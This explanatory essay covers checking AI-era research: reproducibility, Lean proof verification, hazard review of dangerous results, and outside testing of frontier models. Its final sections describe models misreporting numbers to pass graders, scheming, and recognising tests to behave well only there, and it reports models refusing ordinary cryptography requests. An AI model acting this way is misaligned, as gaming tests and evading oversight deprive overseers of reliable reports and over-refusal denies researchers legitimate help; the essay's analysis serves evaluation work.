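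Choosing a method by its test score makes it look better than it is. Suppose five methods are all truly 70% accurate and their errors are independent. On a test with 100 examples, the best of the five will score about 75% on average through luck alone. A reader who sees only the best score cannot correct for this.

Luo and colleagues then asked an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to decide whether particular projects contained such faults. Half of the projects did. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The team had planted some of the faults, so the model might do better or worse on faults that occur naturally.

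Even with the logs, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only one project in ten had a given fault, more than three-quarters of the model's warnings would be false alarms. A newer model would presumably do better with the same logs, but it still could not detect an undisclosed experiment from the paper alone. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals and conferences to require logs and code for research that AI systems carry out.

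Belinda Mo goes further in an ICML 2026 position paper, which elmerdata summarises in the blog post *What Happens When Science Becomes Faster Than Peer Review?* Mo wants research software to save prompts, outputs, model versions and code changes automatically. Software would run routine checks on these records, and people would inspect random samples, flagged cases and the claims with the highest stakes.

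Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers accepted at ICML 2026. In Hugging Face's guide, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the organisers told the agents to identify each paper's claims, test them and publish a log. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Only 266 papers, about 12%, were fully reproducible.

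The other 88% are not necessarily wrong. Some authors had not released the necessary materials, some agents ran smaller versions of the experiments, and independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. A reproducible result can also be wrong. For example, if a safety test contains only easy requests, anyone who repeats it will get the same reassuring result. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) accepts checks for reproducibility and invented citations as filters for integrity, but objects to treating a pass as proof of good science.

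### The Alignment Journal

Checking logs and code takes time that unpaid conference reviewers rarely have. The Alignment Journal, a new publication for research on giving AI systems the right goals and values, plans to pay reviewers roughly $500–2,000 per paper. One draft pay schedule offers $100 plus $20 a page, doubles this for an excellent review, and adds bonuses for speed.

Researchers will be able to volunteer to review any paper that passes the editors' initial screening. Reviewers will stay anonymous during review, but the journal will publish their names by default if it accepts the paper. One reviewer will also write a "reviewer abstract", a public summary that covers the paper's weaknesses and who should read it. This abstract should warn readers if the authors haven't shared the code or data needed to reproduce their work. The organisers tried reviewer abstracts at an earlier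 conference and had very few of the disputes with authors that they had expected.

The Alignment Journal intends to let authors and reviewers use AI freely while holding them responsible for the results. Among its own planned tools, it gives priority to software that finds errors an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two. It also wants AI systems to suggest reviewers, especially from neighbouring fields whose researchers don't cite alignment work. Reviewers may get an AI-written report, but only after they have submitted their own, so that it does not influence their judgement.

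When the Alignment Journal announced its eight senior editors in 2026, it was accepting submissions by invitation and planned to open to everyone in October. It will probably not check many company claims, because its editors want results whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model" and will reject tests of a model's abilities or tendencies that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance. Its scope includes rigorous studies of misalignment in frontier models, but not a company's report that its March model refused 94% of requests.

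### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can sometimes give readers evidence that is much easier to check than an experiment. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, they write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a small program, the kernel, to confirm that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

Writing a proof in Lean used to be slow. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes how even Peter Scholze and Terence Tao, two of the world's leading mathematicians, relied on teams of volunteers to fill in the details of their Lean projects. AI has made it much faster. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in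 Lean and verify it. Anyone can now rerun the check without trusting OpenAI or knowing how its model found the argument.

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more results in 722 papers, far more than mathematicians could referee quickly. Fewer than half of the papers came with Lean code. The company explains in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had consulted an independent advisory group about how to publish the results. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, OpenAI has since retracted three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

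Someone still has to check that the theorem in the code matches the theorem in the paper. theHigherGeometer (2026), quoting Xena, reports that for about 38 of 290 results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" might easily assume it did.

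In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to which any shape equivalent to a four-dimensional sphere when smoothness is ignored is still equivalent when smoothness counts. One counterexample is enough to refute this, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted one. OpenAI's six manuscripts also contain broader claims that need separate checking, including that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

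People also need to check the definitions. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny wrote seven small Lean files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and one that 1 is prime. Automated checks can catch three of the six tricks, such as adding a false axiom. The other three pass every check, including one by a separate kernel, because the files redefine familiar symbols or words, which only a person who reads the definitions will notice. Xena describes tests that readers should run on AI-written Lean code, and pointed out in November that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release.

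A successful check also does not show that the written argument is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in its paper. The theorem is still true if the formal statement is right, but mathematicians who want to learn the method from the paper need to read it critically. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This rules out automatic translation that works for every text, but people can still compare a particular theorem with its Lean version.

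In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, says he believes results that Lean has verified but calls that belief an appeal to authority. He does not consider himself to know such a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. His standard is demanding, and most mathematicians already rely on theorems whose proofs they have never read. But he is right that a check by Lean's kernel does not give anyone an understanding of the proof, and it does not show whether the theorem was worth proving.

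### Why model behaviour has no proof checker

A company cannot use Lean to verify that its model will never help with a cyberattack, because nobody has a formal definition of "help" that covers everything an attacker might find useful. Even with a definition, the company would have to prove that no possible conversation leads the model to give such help. Researchers can prove narrow properties of some neural networks, for example that tiny changes to a certain image will not change the label the network gives it, but they have no comparable method for the advice a chatbot gives.

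Companies therefore have to test samples of behaviour, and even a perfect result on a large test leaves room for failures. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each request, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 2,400 test requests without a failure, the rate of harmful answers could still be about 0.125%, or 1,250 per million requests. This calculation assumes that users' requests resemble the test requests and that the model behaves the same way when it is not being tested.

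A company may replace the model it tested within weeks. Before then, outsiders can repeat the company's test if they have the prompts, the scoring rules and access to the exact version. They can also add requests the company did not think of, and a single harmful answer is enough to refute a claim that the model always refuses harmful requests.

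## Deciding before publication whether a result is too dangerous to share

Referees, reproducibility checklists and proof checkers help readers find out whether a result is right, but a correct result can still do harm when it becomes public. A paper on a dangerous subject may become more dangerous as its quality improves, because a recipe for a poison, for example, is of little use if it is faulty.

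Review for correctness and review for hazard can therefore lead to opposite requests. Suppose researchers discover a jailbreak that makes five companies' AI models answer any question about weapons. A referee checking correctness should ask for the exact prompt so that others can try it, but someone judging the hazard would probably want the authors to leave it out.

### How to make the decision

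A hazard reviewer might begin by asking who could misuse the result. Anyone who can paste text into a chatbot could use a jailbreak. Far fewer people could use a result that requires a specialised laboratory, though some of them might work for a hostile government.

The reviewer then has to estimate how much the paper adds to public knowledge. If a dozen similar prompts already circulate on internet forums, publishing one more makes little difference, however alarming it looks. But a paper that contains nothing new can still be dangerous, for example if it turns scattered facts into clear instructions.

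The benefits matter too, and they often come from a different part of the paper than the danger does. The five companies need the prompt to fix their models, but the authors can send it to them privately. Other researchers mostly need to know why the safeguards failed. The authors therefore have more options than publishing everything or nothing:

| Choice | What the authors do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
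| Full release | Publish the prompt, the explanation and the test results at once | Attackers can use the prompt before the companies fix their models |
| Delayed release | Tell the companies, then publish everything after 90 days | The public doesn't know about the risk in the meantime |
| Partial release | Publish the explanation and results without the prompt | Readers can't fully check the result, and some may work out the prompt |
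| Restricted release | Give everything to approved researchers only | Someone has to choose the researchers, and one of them may leak it |

Authors can't take back what they have published, which is a good reason to hold some material back at first, provided that someone sets a date to reconsider publishing it.

### The H5N1 papers

Biologists argued over these choices in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had made viruses derived from H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. About 60% of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the natural virus hardly ever passed from one person to another. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

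The US government, which had helped fund both projects, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the main conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The advice was not binding, but the journals delayed the papers while the debate continued. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which ended up lasting a year.

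Partial release could work only if scientists and health officials who needed the missing details could still get them, and US officials found no practical way to do this. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board reconsidered at the end of March, after receiving revised manuscripts and new information about the benefits of the work. Fouchier's revision made it clearer, for example, that ferrets infected through the air had not died. The board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Both papers were published with their methods by the end of June.

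By the time the board saw the manuscripts, it was too late to prevent most of the risk. The viruses already existed, so a laboratory accident could have released them whether or not the journals published the papers. Fouchier had also described the work at a conference in September, and the journals' referees had read the papers. Reviewers who look at a project before it starts know less about what the researchers will find, but they can change the experiment, move it to a safer laboratory or refuse to fund it.

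The board had proposed in 2007 that scientists consider possible misuse when they begin a project. In March 2012 the US government told its agencies to review the research they fund for such risks, and in 2014 it made universities and other funded institutions responsible for part of that review.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI made hazard review a public issue in AI in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. The company feared that people would use the model to mass-produce spam, fake news and impersonations. It published a paper about GPT-2 but released only a version of the model less than a tenth of the full size.

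OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, releasing the full model added little risk. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest scored 6.72.

Many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own replication of the full-size model, which they had trained with roughly $50,000 worth of computing. So withholding the full model delayed public access to something similar by about six months. Outside researchers used some of that time to study misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text, but nobody knows whether the delay prevented any harm.

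In 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only as an online service instead of releasing it in stages, and it published no more weights for a language model until 2025. A service lets a company block abusive users or withdraw a model, which staged release does not. A service also lets the company charge for every use, so a preference for services is not strong evidence of caution. Companies now use staged release mostly in the form of limited early access, and they base many release decisions on tests of what the model can do.

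### Impact statements and earlier review

In 2020, NeurIPS tried to make every author think about harm by requiring each submission to include a statement of the work's possible effects on society, good and bad. Reviewers could flag papers for a separate ethics review, and the conference rejected only four submissions on ethical grounds.

Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read 300 of the statements in 2021 and found that they varied widely in specificity. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers and found that authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Authors had little to gain from describing a serious danger in their own paper, and most had little guidance on how to look for one. They also wrote the statements after the research was done, the same stage at which the H5N1 board saw the flu papers.

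NeurIPS dropped its compulsory broader impact statement in 2021 and put questions about harm into its checklist instead. ICML introduced a statement of its own in 2024, but gave authors a ready-made sentence saying that their work has many possible consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". That sentence may be appropriate for an ordinary theory paper, but authors can also use it without having thought about the question.

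In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, published six recommendations on some of these problems. It asked authors to disclose more about possible consequences, research leaders to consider them earlier in a project and to praise staff who identify harms, and conferences to set up a separate process for judging risky papers. The recommendations were sensible but voluntary. NeurIPS still uses ethics reviewers, but they normally see a paper only after it has been submitted and flagged. Companies seldom publish which projects they stopped or changed early, so outsiders can't tell how widely research leaders followed the advice.

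### The cryptography findings of 2026

In 2026 AI companies had to decide whether results were too dangerous to share in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages, bank payments and most other internet traffic. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* openly described two findings that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had helped produce. Neither finding affected any system in use.

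Anthropic was more careful with theoretical results about post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to resist future quantum computers. It showed them to members of a new panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, on 16 November and published them on 30 November. The panel released its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. It had made its own estimate of how much computing an attack would take, and concluded that the results fell far short of threatening current standards. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, Anthropic had also shown the results to the US government.

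This is a good model for hazard review. People with no stake in the company saw the whole result, had two weeks to study it, and published an opinion under their own names. It was also an easy case. The security expert Schneier (2026) pointed out in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* that a result can be major news for cryptographers without breaking the encryption on any real traffic.

A separate set of findings was harder to handle. The National Security Agency (NSA) protects American government communications and breaks foreign codes. On 2 December, it and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of classified and military systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography.

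Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. The companies said they had since restricted access to the findings and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries. They said that the findings did not affect the US post-quantum standards, and that they would move most of their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. This approach combines restricted release of the findings with a very limited partial release to everyone else.

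The government may have gone beyond giving advice. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* story in which unnamed sources said the NSA had asked the two companies to pause such research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Reuters then reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused work. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) lists rules that Reuters said the agency was considering, including security clearances for researchers and a requirement to show findings to the government first.

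The accounts don't fully agree. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) also reported a request to pause but could not establish whether every company had complied. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their statement. In *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, Barrett (2026) reported that on 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for one.

If the request was real, it came after the discoveries, as the H5N1 board's advice had. OpenAI seems to have acted somewhat earlier in the process. Faisal cites a report by The Information that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's models for mathematics that might defeat encryption.

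### Careful disclosure without slower research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, objects to slowing the research itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, especially while others need time to respond, and she welcomes coordination with security agencies on such disclosures. But people trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would give them less reason to trust it. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is standard in the field and does not depend on her business.

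Anthropic and OpenAI cite her in their joint statement, but they also announce stronger safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A model can't easily distinguish an attacker from a professor testing the same system. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, reports that models are already refusing ordinary requests from academic cryptographers that the same models would have helped with a few weeks earlier. These are anecdotes from colleagues, but they are what one would expect from such safeguards. When an AI model is a main tool for making discoveries, restricting it slows research, even if the company only means to prevent misuse.

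Grubbs fears that the NSA could use AI safety to gain control over academic cryptography, which it has sought at various times for half a century. The agency got a milder arrangement after a committee of American academics and officials recommended in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send it cryptography papers before publication. Authors could ignore the agency's advice, and public research flourished. Security clearances and compulsory review before publication would be much harder to ignore.

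### If rivals will find it anyway

Goldwasser also doubts that anyone can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few laboratories. If others will soon make the same discovery, withholding it may seem pointless.

That doesn't follow, because a delay can still help. Let $F$ be the number of months that defenders need to fix a weakness, and $R$ the number of months before an attacker rediscovers it. If the discoverers publish at once, and attackers can use the result immediately, systems are exposed for $F$ months. If they warn defenders privately and publish nothing until the fix is complete, the exposure is

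$$\max(0,\;F-R)$$

With $F=12$ and $R=8$, secrecy cuts the exposure from 12 months to 4. But defenders who know less may work more slowly. If secrecy delays the fix to 18 months, the exposure is 10 months and most of the benefit is gone. If an attacker already knows about the weakness, $R$ is zero, and secrecy can't shorten the exposure but can lengthen it.

For cryptography, $F$ is large. A June 2026 executive order gave US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum methods. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that $R$ may be small. Withholding the details therefore gains useful time but cannot protect the slowest organisations. It does even less for messages that spies have already recorded, which they can decrypt whenever they learn how. The delay is best used to speed up the fix, and the agencies were right to issue a public call to upgrade.

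### If secrecy prevents scrutiny and defence

Defenders can begin this upgrade without knowing what the weakness is, which is unusually lucky, but they still have to decide which systems to upgrade first and how much disruption to risk. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) warns that a rushed change could take important systems down, and complains that experts who know the facts have promised to keep them secret. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) describes how speculation grew more dire in the absence of information, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

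Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. The easiest cryptographic results to check are often the most dangerous. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that researchers who have completely broken a scheme can send others the code and let them watch it work, but for subtler results, experts have to check exactly what the researchers have proved.

Sometimes researchers can demonstrate an attack without revealing the method. For instance, a sceptic could write a new puzzle that only someone with a working attack could solve. But this can't support the companies' main reassurance, that there is no immediate threat. To judge that claim, someone has to examine the findings and estimate how quickly others could improve on them.

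Soghoian would brief independent cryptographers and allow them to speak publicly. That seems better than either publishing everything or relying on the NSA, which breaks codes itself and may benefit from a weakness others don't know about. The Cryptography Incident Review Group has shown that such a panel can work quickly. It also asks AI companies to share which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Knowing about these failed attacks would help defenders choose what to use, and most of them would be of little use to attackers.

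In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) argues that limits on research would leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed, because fewer people would be looking for vulnerabilities. This is a strong argument against a broad, lasting ban, but a weaker one against a short pause while defenders respond to something researchers have already found.

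### If companies present commercial secrecy as caution

A company that withholds its methods for safety reasons also keeps them from competitors. When OpenAI declined to describe how it had trained GPT-4, it cited competition and safety in the same sentence, so readers could not tell which mattered more. A company can also make its model seem more impressive by calling it too dangerous to release, as critics said OpenAI did with GPT-2.

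The cryptography case looks more genuine. Two competitors issued the same statement, and government agencies that had received the disclosures confirmed that the discoveries were real and affected systems in use. Still, a real hazard doesn't justify every omission. The companies gave no date for reconsidering and did not explain why they were withholding the timing of the discoveries as well as the methods. There may be a good reason, since the timing could help a rival estimate how difficult the work was, but it would also help a commercial competitor.

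A company could make a decision to withhold a result more credible, without revealing the dangerous part, by stating what kind of information it left out, who outside the company has seen it, and when it will review the decision. Independent evaluators sometimes face a similar credibility problem when a developer redacts their reports.

The restrictions reportedly under discussion would also cover the models. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, the possible rules include limits on commercial users' ability to find cryptographic weaknesses with AI. Withholding a paper achieves little if customers can reproduce the discovery with the same model.

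## Testing a model from outside the company

A company that keeps its methods secret can still let outsiders test its model. Companies invite some evaluators to test a model before release. Other researchers test it afterwards as ordinary customers, often without asking permission.

### From agreement to report

An invited test starts with an agreement on what the evaluator may use, keep secret and publish. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that both sides have something to protect. The developer doesn't want its model or methods to leak. The evaluator doesn't want the developer to see its unpublished test questions, because the developer could train its model to answer them.

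The company provides one version of the model, and the evaluator chooses the tasks. To find out whether the model could hack into a company, the evaluator could ask it multiple-choice questions about computer security, which are quick to mark. Testing the model on a simulated network gives better evidence, but the network can take months to build.

A model that fails a task may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, lacked a tool or run out of time. Evaluators therefore try to draw out its full ability, a process they call elicitation. A low score after little elicitation is weak evidence that a model is harmless. Evaluators may ask the company to provide a "helpful-only" version, which it hasn't trained to refuse, and to switch off the filters that check questions and answers. They also try different prompts, allow several attempts, and connect the model to software that lets it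 use tools and work in many steps. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that this software can change the results considerably even when the model stays the same.

A program can score some tasks, but people still need to read some of the model's work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes testing an Anthropic model for cheating. The automatic grader flagged solutions that looked honest, but it was right because the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

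Finally, the evaluator writes a report, which the company may check for trade secrets before publication. Readers need to know what access the evaluator had, because finding no problems means much more after a thorough search than after a few hundred questions.

### What each kind of access can show

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that evaluators need more than the ability to ask a model questions. They distinguish these kinds of access:

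| Access | What the evaluator gets | Questions it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box (queries only) | The model's answers, sometimes with its written reasoning | Can the model do this dangerous thing? Does this jailbreak work? |
| Grey-box (some internals) | Also, for example, the probability of each possible next word | How close did the model come to a harmful answer? |
| White-box (all internals) | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to retrain the model | Has safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hidden it? |
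| Outside-the-box (documents and staff) | Training data, code, internal test results and help from employees | Where did a problem come from? What did the company already know? |

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. Gradients show how its output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly.

Querying a model can reveal failures but can't guarantee there are none, because a model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. Evaluators have to guess which inputs matter, and they will probably miss the strange ones. Some jailbreaks look like gibberish to a person, and the best methods for finding them use gradients. Researchers first developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using full access to an open model.

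Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new examples, can show whether a dangerous ability survives underneath the safety training. Researchers have used a small number of harmful examples to undo that safety training almost entirely in some models. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues class some of it as grey-box. An evaluator should therefore list the methods it used, not just the category of access.

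A model's internals can also provide evidence that it lacks a fault. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users according to their politics. Evaluators who can only query the model can collect examples and look for flattery. If evaluators can also read the model's activations, and can't tell from them whether a user is conservative or liberal, they have better evidence that the model isn't adapting to the user's politics. But methods for reading activations are still imperfect, so evaluators might find nothing because their method is poor.

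*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends queries as the necessary minimum. They work on any kind of model, and they show how the system itself behaves, whereas a model that evaluators have retrained may behave differently. The two positions are compatible. One successful query is enough to prove that a model can do something dangerous, but showing that it can't or won't takes more than queries.

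Documents help evaluators design tests and find problems the company already knows about, but someone may need to explain them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Such access is easiest for evaluators who work inside the company.

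Companies worry that giving evaluators deeper access will lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues answer that a company can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators run their analyses through an interface or in a secure room on its premises. Evaluators can also sign confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do. Employees may be a bigger risk than evaluators, since AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers.

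### What a thousand clean tests prove

Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. The earlier formula gives a 95% upper bound of $3/n$ on the failure rate after $n$ independent tests without a failure, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

If users then make ten million similar requests, the clean result is compatible with as many as 30,000 harmful answers.

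| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Harmful answers in ten million uses, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true number of harmful answers may well be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. One failure among the 1,000 requests would raise the upper bound to about 0.47%, or 47,000 harmful answers.

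Even these figures are optimistic, because tests are rarely independent. An evaluator might write 50 scenarios and reword each one 20 times. If the model responds the same way to every wording of a scenario, the evaluator has effectively run only 50 trials, and the bound is about 6%.

The requests in a test also differ from those in real use. Suppose 0.1% of the ten million real requests use a trick that the evaluator didn't think of, and the trick works half the time. That makes 5,000 harmful answers, and the evaluator wouldn't see one however many times they repeated the original 1,000 requests. Attackers also search for failures deliberately and tell each other what works, so one discovery can lead to thousands of failures.

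Companies can help evaluators make their tests more realistic. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published tests of how 77 model variants respond to people in mental health crises. OpenAI and Anthropic provided anonymised information about real conversations, which Transluce used to make its simulated ones more realistic. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to study how the interfaces evaluators usually test differ from the apps most people use.

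Transluce found that newer models respond much better to people in obvious crisis but still sometimes handle less clear cases poorly, such as roleplay about suicide. It simulated over 50,000 conversations, or about 650 per model variant. Even with no failures in those 650 conversations, a variant could still fail in nearly 0.5% of similar ones.

### The British test of GPT-6.2 Astra

It is easier to prove that a model has a dangerous ability than to prove that it lacks one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, demonstrated such an ability in OpenAI models on 1 December 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests of the models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks.

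Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the test range, which it calls Zero Energy. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted weakness for models to find.

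| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra has only 11 completed attempts because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve attempts is a small sample, but if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below $0.05^{1/12}$, or about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding all 12 times. The five hours in Constantin's headline was the time for the fastest attempt, and the median was about three times as long.

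AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its short abstract that the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which is the most important condition of the tests. Disabling them is the right way to measure ability, which matters if someone steals a model or gets around its safeguards, but it doesn't measure what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the simulation also had no security team watching, and that a setup error gave the model more access at the start than AISI had intended.

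The error makes it harder to know how GPT-6.2 Astra would do on the network AISI meant to build. It probably doesn't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time even though it may have had the same head start. Only repeat runs on a corrected network could show how much the error mattered. AISI deserves credit for disclosing it, since readers would have had little chance of finding it themselves.

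AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's own judgement that both models have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

### Short windows and final versions

According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released the model. Four days were enough because AISI had already built the range. An evaluator who notices something unexpected during a four-day test has little time to design a new test for it.

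The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, recommends at least 20 business days for most external tests. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 got about a week. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing methods and can't rerun tests that went wrong. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, also warns that independent evaluators lack the time and access they need. A longer window can cause delay, and if the company keeps changing the model during those 20 days, the evaluators may have tested a version that it never releases.

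Charnock and colleagues would give outside testers more access when the stakes are higher. They suggest queries and basic information for minor updates, grey-box access and more information for large gains in ability, and white-box access when a release depends on the result. These access levels are separate from assurance levels, which grade confidence in an audit. The code refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods without defining them. Charnock and colleagues think these terms match their three access levels, which would make "best practice" the lowest.

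Evaluators usually see only the final checkpoint, the copy of the model saved at the end of training. Suppose an early checkpoint often lied in tests and the company trained it until it stopped. The training may have made the model honest, or it may have taught the model to lie only when nobody would notice. The final checkpoint could get the same clean score in either case. Tests of earlier checkpoints and records of what the company rewarded would help evaluators tell the difference.

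Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals their developers don't want), therefore proposes that outsiders assess training runs. The evaluators would examine sensitive records and publish only their conclusion. They would know less than the developer about any one run, but they could build up expertise in scheming and use it at several companies. Apollo would be an obvious candidate for this work, so it stands to benefit from the proposal, but the point about final checkpoints is sound.

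Testing should continue after release. AISI recommends new tests when a company adds something like web search to a model, and when outside advances let users get more out of the model. Otherwise, a company could add web search and keep citing a favorable test done without it.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in tests and behave differently afterwards, so it argues that outside evaluators need white-box access.

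Running more tests doesn't solve the problem of evaluation awareness. A model might give a harmful answer to 1% of requests in ordinary use, but recognise 90% of tests and always behave well in those. It would have about a 37% chance of a perfect score in 1,000 tests, compared with about 1 in 23,000 if it couldn't recognise any of them. An evaluator who ran a million tests would measure a failure rate of about 0.1%, a tenth of the real one.

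Models have become much better at recognising tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) cited awareness of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) discusses Anthropic's figure of 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The methods differ, so these numbers shouldn't all be read as a single trend. Anthropic counts only the transcripts in which internal evidence connects the awareness to a choice the model made, so an outsider who can only query the model couldn't check its figures. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic doesn't report how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

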